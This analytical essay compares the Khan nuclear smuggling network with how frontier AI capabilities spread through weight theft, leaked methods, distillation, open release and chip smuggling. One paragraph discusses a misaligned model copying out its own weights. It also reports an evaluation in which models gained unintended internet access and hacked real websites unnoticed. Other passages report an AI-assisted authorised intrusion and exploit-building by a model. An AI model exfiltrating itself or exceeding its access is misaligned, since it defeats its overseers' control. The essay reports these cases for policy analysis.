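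The agency was more effective once it had specific claims to check. Its inspectors had found traces of enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, which could have meant that Libya had secretly enriched uranium itself. Libya said the traces came from its foreign suppliers. In May 2005 Pakistan handed over centrifuge components for analysis, and the results, along with those from other samples, supported Libya's explanation.

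Intelligence agencies knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought but not how well its technicians could use it. In 1999, American analysts thought Libya might have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, after learning of the foreign help, they changed the date to 2007, which a 2004 assessment found unrealistic. The US commission blamed the mistake partly on how much of the analysts' information was about purchases.

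Even a government that confesses to a weapons program may not disclose all of it. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, Libya's interim government found several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard agent that he had hidden from the disarmament teams.

### The electronic files

The allies could remove Libya's equipment. In January 2004 an American transport aircraft flew out the uranium gas and the most important centrifuge parts. In March a ship took the bulkier items, including the uranium conversion plant and the remaining components for thousands of centrifuges. The weapon documents were held outside Libya under IAEA seal.

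The network's information was much harder to remove. In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA noted that much of the sensitive information from the network was electronic, which made it easier to use and pass on, and called this a matter of serious concern. The information covered both enrichment and weapon design. Some members of the network had documents on processing and shaping highly enriched uranium and on testing weapon components, and these were more up to date than a related document found in Iran.

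The worst known case involved the Tinners, whose computers Swiss investigators seized in 2004. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that encrypted files on the computers included designs for smaller and more advanced nuclear weapons than the one in the design found in Libya. Libya's design came from a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The newer weapons would fit on Iranian and North Korean missiles. When Pakistani officials heard about these designs, they realised they must have come from Pakistan's own arsenal.

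The CIA had paid the Tinners for information, but Albright reports that they had apparently not told it about these files, which were among the network's most dangerous documents. The United States learned of the files from the IAEA, which the Swiss had asked for help in 2006.

The Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence in the Tinner case. In May 2008 the Swiss president confirmed this and said the aim was to keep the material from terrorists and unauthorised states. The Tech's *At U.S. Prodding, Switzerland Destroyed Kahn Network Data* (2008) attributes the decision to American pressure, and Albright and Rietz add that the order also covered any evidence of the Tinner family's links to the CIA. They put the loss at about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes, on more than 80 drives. Albright's earlier figure was just over 1,000 megabytes, or about 1 gigabyte,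 so the two estimates may not cover the same material.

The destruction did not even clear out Switzerland's own archives. Officials had made several copies of important records and shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA. The order was so secret that nobody could search every office for copies. Enough evidence resurfaced for prosecutors to rebuild their case.

The Swiss could not find every copy in their own government, so they had little hope of finding the ones that smugglers had made. Investigators reportedly found the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others must have received it too. The nuclear case most resembles copied software, including stolen model weights, in that recovering one copy does not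 show how many others exist.

When paper records go missing, they can leave a gap in the numbering that inspectors can ask about, whereas copying a computer file leaves no such gap. Inspectors found a gap of this kind in an older set of documents in Libya. In the late 1980s, a supplier unconnected with Khan had provided microfiches of designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant that could separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. IAEA staff traced some of the engineers, who knew in 1986 that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. Libya could not explain in detail how it had acquired the documents. Their most sensitive parts were missing, and the numbers on the two storage boxes were not consecutive, which suggested that there had once been more boxes. Libya said it had received nothing else, and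 the inspectors could not resolve the question.

The harm done by the electronic designs is unknown. There is no public proof that Iran, North Korea or anyone else received the advanced ones. An IAEA official quoted in The Independent's *Blueprint for nuclear bomb on internet, warns UN* said that "the genie is out of the bottle", but also that the blueprint was incomplete and would be very complicated for a terrorist group to use. The centrifuge files may matter more in the long run, because they cover how to produce the bomb material that any weapon design requires. Albright and Hinderstein regard the network's library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to its success, and warn that the library could form the core of another network.

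### Few convictions

Albright and Rietz counted more than 50 key members of the network, very few of whom spent long in prison. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who organised the equipment for feeding and emptying Libya's centrifuges, was sentenced to five and a half years in prison and served two. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges received sentences of up to 18 years but served mostly house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charging him. Courts never tried Peter Griffin or the managers of the Malaysian factory. As of 2005, Pakistan had detained many people and prosecuted none.

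The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to helping Libya's weapons programme. Urs received just over four years and his brother Marco a shorter term, but both had already served their time while awaiting trial. Friedrich, whom the judges considered the ringleader, received probation. The judges thought these penalties too light but accepted the plea deal because the government had destroyed so much evidence that a full trial might have collapsed. They also doubted that the family had helped the CIA out of principle, noting that Tahir had been slow to pay the Tinners.

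Albright and Rietz, whose institute had assisted the prosecutors, think the verdict will deter other smugglers. That seems optimistic, since so many participants escaped trial. The law did improve, at least on paper, in April 2004, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear weapons to non-state actors and to maintain export controls. RUSI noted in 2023 that no network quite like Khan's had appeared since, though Iran and North Korea had continued to buy parts illicitly for themselves.

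The shortage of trials also made it harder to trace the files. In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein hoped that prosecutions would fill the remaining gaps in what outsiders knew, since Pakistan would not let outsiders question Khan. He died in 2021. The Tinners refused to tell the Swiss authorities where the weapon designs were, and their plea bargain spared them a full trial. In 2012, Albright and Rietz wrote that the family was still suspected of having copies.

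## By what routes do frontier AI capabilities spread today?

Frontier AI capabilities spread by four main routes. Thieves can copy a model's weights, insiders or intruders can steal the methods that produced it, rivals can train their own models on its answers (distillation), and developers can publish the weights. The public evidence on these routes is uneven. Open releases are public, and American agencies and companies have described distillation in some detail. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing technology for training large models. Most public information about the theft of frontier weights concerns how weak the defences are.

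### Theft of weights

The usual measure of how well a company protects its weights is a set of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five classes of attacker to training methods.

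| Level | Strongest attacker the defences should stop | What protecting training methods at this level involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good practice common in the industry |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
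| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | Leading state agencies in top-priority operations | Stricter forms of the level 4 measures |

Attackers' resources increase greatly between levels. RAND pictured the level 3 attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the level 5 attacker as about a thousand with several years and up to $1 billion.

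On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, also said that neither is fully at level 3 and that China could overcome defences of that standard.

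Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to an exact rating, since outsiders can miss safeguards and weaknesses that a company doesn't publicize. But it does little to answer the main charge, most of which Anthropic had already conceded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put two groups "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who exploit chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, is secure enough against them. The case against OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the anonymous sources.

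thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, complains that Anthropic's weight security is still at ASL-3. This is a tier of the company's own safety policy, which happens to share a number with RAND's scale but is a separate standard. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into unusual forms of security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers in the world. It aims to complete that work by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Until then it will be building more and more valuable models behind defences that it considers inadequate against states.

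Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that American companies should stop pushing the frontier until they can prevent a state from stealing their models. Harjas reasons that the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself would wipe out the American lead just when developers needed that lead to slow down and work on safety. The argument assumes that the thief has enough chips to use the model and that a state would find the theft easy, but nobody has shown that model weights are easy to steal.

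Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more. Pakistan's government faced a similar choice over Khan and put its weapons programme first.

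In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. RAND based its levels on the assumption that what an attacker can do depends on its people, time and money. If AI tools let a criminal group do work that used to require a state, a company could become easier to steal from even if its defences stayed the same.

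The accounts of the Financial Times report describe exposure but do not mention an actual theft. The clearest public cases of leaked weights were onward transfers by people outside the company that trained the model, to whom it had given access. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its time.

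The small number of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the owner may not notice that somebody has copied the weights, or may notice and keep quiet. Khan's 1991 delivery to Libya stayed secret for 16 years even though it included physical goods.

Stealing access to a model does less lasting damage than stealing its weights. According to reports in April 2026, people had misused contractors' access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. They could use the model only on servers that someone else controlled. The owner of such servers can block an intruder's access but can't stop someone from using a stolen copy of the weights elsewhere.

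A model might also copy out its own weights, a route with no parallel in the Khan case. Anthropic's August report includes this among eight ways a misaligned model, one acting against its developers' intentions, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch the attempt and limit the harm. thezvi is unconvinced, and points out that the company was slow to notice a related failure. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. No weights escaped, but the episode gives reason to doubt that monitoring would catch every attempt.

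The nearest nuclear counterpart to ordinary theft of model weights by people is the electronic weapon designs on the Tinner family's computers. Unlike stolen weights, those designs were not usable by themselves.

### Leakage of algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure the value of training methods by the computing power they save. In language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with two years' worth of other people's methods would need about an eighth as much computing power to reach the same result. This is an average over many innovations, so a thief who took a single document would probably gain much less. Still, this rate of improvement is why the researchers think theft could save a rival years of work.

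Methods are harder to keep secret than weights. A company can hold its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code on developers' hard drives, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. An important idea may be short enough to pass on in a conversation or read off somebody's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas. The experts they consulted thought many routes that involve people rather than computer intrusion were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also give secrets away by accident at a conference or a party.

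Those ratings are expert judgements, since there is no count of incidents to check them against. The best-documented case did involve an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The material described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

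Ding's case closely resembles Khan's theft from Almelo. Each man used a legitimate job at a Western company to copy documents, intending to build something similar in another country. Google was also slow to find out. According to prosecutors, it discovered the main copying only around the beginning of 2024, more than a year and a half after it started. But Khan went home to a government that gave him a laboratory and almost unlimited money, while Ding was arrested before his company had achieved anything notable.

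Ding's conviction supports only limited conclusions about leakage. Much of what he took concerned how to build and run a computing system, which is closer to the layout of an enrichment plant than to a recipe for a better model. The conviction for economic espionage also does not mean that China's government sent him, because American law requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

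Outsiders have reached such material too. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public.

A more recent break-in caused no harm because the intruders wanted to report it. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in July 2026, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. The researchers took over two employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code, where they left a harmless proposed change as proof.

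The Hacktron episode is better evidence that a state could steal a frontier company's methods than that it could steal its weights, though Harjas treats it as evidence that a state could easily steal everything the company has. Many employee accounts need access to code that is worked on every day, so an intruder who controls one of them may already be able to see valuable material. Weights do not have to be so accessible, and nothing in these reports indicates that the researchers could have copied any.

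Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Levels 1 and 2 require little more than sensible practice, and they think an ordinary company could probably manage level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would restrict whom researchers talk to and where they travel, and a company might need its government's help to achieve them. An organisation could therefore reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. But it cannot protect its methods without also protecting its weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it.

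Compartments reduce the number of people who can leak a secret, but the Khan case suggests they also reduce the number who might notice that a colleague is selling it, as happened at Khan's laboratory. A secret AI project with strict compartments would need somebody with the authority and knowledge to look across all of them.

Even a perfect defence against theft would not stop capabilities from spreading legally. AI companies routinely compete for one another's staff, and engineers who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them. The closest parallel in the Khan case is the coaching his network sold.

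### Distillation

A company needs only a model's answers, not its weights, to distil it. Developers use the technique legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, often while hiding who they are.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. The agencies described large-scale copying, partly through resellers of access to the models, and a switch to a new model within 24 hours. In a threat intelligence report published two days later, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for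 surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Anthropic had given figures for some of this activity in February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or roughly 1 percent of the total. A combined figure for "Chinese companies" can hide large differences in how much each of them copied.

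The providers hold most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot examine their records of which accounts asked which questions to check whether the accounts belonged to the companies named. The providers also compete with the companies they accuse. Heavy use of a rival's model does not prove distillation, since developers also question other companies' models at length to compare them with their own. Coordinated use of thousands of false accounts is harder to explain innocently. A switch to a new model within a day also suggests an organised operation that was following the provider's releases closely.

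This evidence does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the copying. The companies had a commercial reason to do it, because a strong model's answers are a cheap source of training data. Investigators of the Khan network had much more evidence, and they still disagree about how much the Pakistani state approved. A government may also tolerate a practice that benefits it without directing it, and account records would look the same in either case.

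A White House memo on distillation acknowledges that the copies do not match the original. This is to be expected, because the answers used to train a copy show only how the stronger model handles the questions asked, and the copy can fall short on everything else. It is also hard to tell how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, describes Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but a company that copies some answers may also do a lot of good research of its own.

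The resellers closely resemble the middlemen in Dubai. Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China, so a customer there needs an intermediary, much as Khan's customers needed a front company and a false end-user certificate. In both trades, the original supplier may believe it is filling a normal order. The copying itself is more like what Iran and probably North Korea did when they studied sample centrifuges and built their own versions.

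Distillation works only if outsiders can put questions to the model. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including a worry that release would speed up others' progress. Competitors cannot send millions of questions to an unreleased model. A covert AI project that kept its model to itself would likewise be hard to distil from, though theft and departing staff could still spread the model's capabilities. If the project sold the model's services under another name, or used the model to write large amounts of published text, others could distil from it to some extent.

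### Open release

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model, run it without the developer's permission and train it further. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a prominent example. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that its release brought a year's worth of unresolved policy arguments into one news cycle.

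Companies have commercial reasons to publish their models, such as winning users and weakening competitors that charge for access, and some of their staff also believe in doing so. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post from September 2026 by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with much weaker versions. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He also expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year, but sees no point in slowing down because other companies would continue.

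Liu's complaint about the few holders of a powerful technology resembles Khan's. Liu's remark about other companies also recalls the Western suppliers who sold to Pakistan because somebody else would have taken the order. But Liu was writing in a personal post, not stating DeepSeek's policy, and he was defending open publication, which is lawful. Khan also complained about secrecy, but he published only some technical papers and charged for the rest.

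Open release has no real counterpart in the nuclear case. Khan's business depended on scarcity, since a government would not have paid him millions for drawings it could get for free. He also had few customers, and once intelligence agencies had found the network, they could try to identify them. Nobody can identify everyone who has a copy of a published model. There is also no central supplier to shut down, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on.

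Most open releases are primary proliferation, so they fall outside the problem that Khan represents. A release is different if the developer built its model partly by copying someone else's. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, and if the copied answers contributed to Kimi K3, then the release gave the whole world some of what Moonshot had taken from Claude. That would be secondary proliferation with an unlimited number of recipients. Neither condition is certain, and Anthropic's accusation does not show what any one model gained. Even if both conditions hold, the public received at most a partial imitation of Claude.

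Export controls are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that the United States had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. The government could bargain over those models because Anthropic ran them itself and could decide who used them. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, neither the American nor the Chinese government could require safeguards from people who had already downloaded them.

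## What does a recipient still need once it has the weights or the methods?

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would be much better off than Libya was. Libya never got its ready-made centrifuges working as a cascade, whereas people in many countries download published weights and run them on rented servers. Someone who had only the training methods would have far more left to do, because training also takes chips, data and skilled staff.

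### Copying a model and running it

Whoever holds the weights needs little else to copy them. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, for a total of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second would copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, and the owner's security staff would have more time to notice.

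To run the model, the recipient needs enough fast memory for the weights, plus working memory for each session (one continuous stream of work by the model). Nvidia's H200, from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.8 terabytes a second. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes and can read 8 terabytes a second. A server usually holds eight chips. One H200 server can hold the terabyte of weights but has little memory left for sessions, so the table uses two servers.

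The table assumes that each session uses ten gigabytes of working memory. It also assumes that speed is limited because the chips read all the weights and working memory once each time they add a word fragment to every session. The price comes from a shipment that Malaysian customs intercepted in 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) gives its value, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* lists 30 servers, so each was worth about $0.4 million.

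| Illustrative one-terabyte model | Two H200 servers | One B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 2.26 terabytes | 2.30 terabytes |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 1.26 terabytes | 1.30 terabytes |
| Sessions at once | About 125 | About 130 |
| Top speed of each session | 34 word fragments a second | 28 word fragments a second |
| Servers needed for 10,000 sessions | About 160 | About 77 |
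| Cost of those servers | About $65 million | About $31 million |

A recipient could run 10,000 sessions in a fairly small facility, because one loaded set of weights can serve many sessions at once. If every copy needed its own server, the 10,000 servers would cost about $4 billion and need a large data centre. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that $2.5 billion worth of AI servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. At that rate, the servers in the table would need roughly one to three megawatts. The recipient would need a large data centre only for something like a million sessions.

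The least certain number is the working memory, which varies greatly between models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents with today's most capable models, but about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient one. The choice of model therefore changes the result by a factor of roughly 10 to 60 on the same hardware, and the table could be wrong by as much for any particular stolen model.

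An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, slightly more than four full-time employees. Running 10,000 sessions nonstop would therefore match the working hours of more than 40,000 people, though the value of those hours depends on the quality of the work.

### Weights age, and methods last longer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish theft of weights from theft of training methods by what the thief can do next. Someone with the weights can use the model immediately, without any research, and can train it further for a particular purpose. Stealing a training method gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it to improve one model after another.

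Stolen weights don't include later improvements, so once the developer has trained a better model, the thief has to steal again or fall behind. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants the model for. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that when AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. A year-old stolen model would be a poor choice for that, and probably also for breaking into computers whose owners defend them with newer models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as capable of it three years later, and will be less dangerous only if defences against the weapon have improved.

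A method loses its value when a better one replaces it or when other developers discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this may take anything from weeks to years. Their example of a method that lasts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a model to use, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

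Better methods reduce the cost of training but do not remove it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models in 2024 and 2025 that matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better algorithms. It reported spending $5.6 million on one model's final training run, but that figure left out earlier experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A poor state with DeepSeek's methods but not its data centres could not have trained these models.

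Some methods need much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques that developers apply after the main training or while the model is running. These are relatively cheap and simple, so a small team could use them to improve a model whose weights are already public. A thief who cannot use a method can still sell it to somebody who can. Khan also sold to others, but unlike such a thief, he could use what he sold.

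### Does a lack of skill hold recipients back?

A lack of tacit knowledge slowed the Soviet bomb project and Khan's customers, but it should be a much smaller obstacle to running a stolen model. Many engineers already run published models, and most of what they know would apply to a stolen one. A closed model may depend on software that its owner never released, and a thief who took only the weights would have to write a replacement. This would delay competent engineers, but probably for less time than the years Libya spent trying to make one centrifuge spin.

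Pilz and colleagues describe training a frontier model as a sophisticated engineering challenge, and warn that a large amount of computing power does not guarantee a powerful model. Some of the methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss can be described in a few sentences, but others are complete training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. A recipient of one of these systems would have to understand the code well enough to adapt it to different chips and data. A state with few experienced engineers would be in roughly the same position as Libya when its committee began to study Khan's drawings.

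Unlike Libya, a recipient could ask a model for help. Iran could copy a sample centrifuge, but had to save its technical questions for meetings with its suppliers. A capable model can answer questions at any hour, write software and look for the fault when the software fails. It can also supply skills that its holder lacks. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, on six versions of the Firefox web browser. GLM 5.3 built a working attack on each for about $1,000 by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This work normally requires specialists, but anyone who downloaded the model could have had it done.

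There is weaker evidence that a stolen model could train its own successor. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The following month it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI studies AI trends and does not train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about training them. But it counts against the assumption, in Harjas's argument about theft, that the thief gets a model that can do AI research by itself. That assumption may soon become true, since the models have been improving quickly.

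A model that overstates its own success is most dangerous to an inexperienced team like Libya's, which needs the advice most and is least able to check it. Advice about software is easier to check than advice about centrifuges, because engineers can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works. But a mistake in a large training run is harder to catch, and may waste weeks of computing time before anyone notices.

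Kemp blamed Libya's failure on its political and bureaucratic institutions. A model could have explained rotor dynamics to Libyan technicians, but they would still have worked for an organisation that left equipment in storage for years. AI advice helps most where technical knowledge is lacking, and much less where a government cannot manage a project, unless the government lets the model do most of the managing.

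### The hardware bottleneck

Chips are the hardest thing for a recipient to copy. Sastry and colleagues observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. A chip can be in only one place, and its owner can keep other people from using it. Since 2022 the United States has used these properties to limit China's access to advanced chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since then is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

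These controls restrict training and mass use much better than they stop someone from running a stolen model. The 30 servers seized in Malaysia could have run between about 1,900 and 3,900 sessions of the model in the table, depending on their chips. A government that loses track of one such shipment loses track of very little of the world's computing power, but enough to make stolen weights useful.

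Smugglers have moved far more than that. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is large, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries often count trade differently for innocent reasons.

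The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Grunewald, drawing mainly on press reports, says it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

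In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of these servers. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

Chip smugglers use many of the same methods as Khan's suppliers. The shipping papers for the *BBC China* listed its cargo as used machine parts, and those for the servers seized in Malaysia listed electric components. Khan's goods passed through Dubai, where officials asked few questions, and the chips go through trading centres in Southeast Asia. In most of Grunewald's cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business would plausibly need. OBON's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country whose data centres had only a few hundred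 in total. Western agencies missed a similar sign in the 1980s, when Khan placed oversized orders.

Some buyers seem willing to supply others. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that say they resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says its chips came from Malaysia. These are advertisements, and the companies may not deliver, just as some of the Khan network's offers came to nothing. If they do deliver, secondary proliferation of chips is already happening.

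Iran used the centrifuges it bought from Khan's network as models and was soon making its own. Nobody can do that with a few thousand smuggled Nvidia chips, because manufacturing them takes plants and equipment that very few companies have. A customer who wants to keep up must smuggle each new generation, which gives investigators another chance each time. China does make its own AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve substantially by 2030, though export controls limit how it can expand.

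### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. Megaspeed installed many of its servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Khan's customers had no such option, since nobody offered Libya time on a centrifuge plant in another country.

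The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

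Park (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips by the American government's formula. That threshold would cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model, but not everyone who might want to run a stolen one, since 760 chips could handle several thousand sessions of the model in the table. Renting still carries a risk that owning does not, because the server company keeps records of its customers and can cut them off.

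### How the bottleneck loosens

Chips stay scarce, but the amount of computing power that a given capability requires keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a simple model. The money a developer invests, *i*, buys an amount of computing power that depends on the price of hardware, *f_h*. Algorithms, *f_a*, then turn that computing power into a model's performance, *p*:

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

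As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year, so the developers with the largest budgets keep moving ahead (the performance effect). A capability therefore spreads to smaller developers while the leaders go on to new ones. The leaders lose this advantage only where performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so better ones add almost nothing.

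The cost of training can fall very quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Hobbhahn and colleagues that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in three years.

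That estimate assumes everyone has access to the better algorithms. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so an outsider's costs should fall more slowly, unless the outsider steals the methods or hires someone who knows them. Stealing methods therefore weakens export controls, even though no chip crosses a border.

The price of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. An OpenAI model that scored 75 percent on a test of advanced science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well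 for 0.04 cents a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. Both studies measured prices, which also fall when companies compete harder or sell at a loss.

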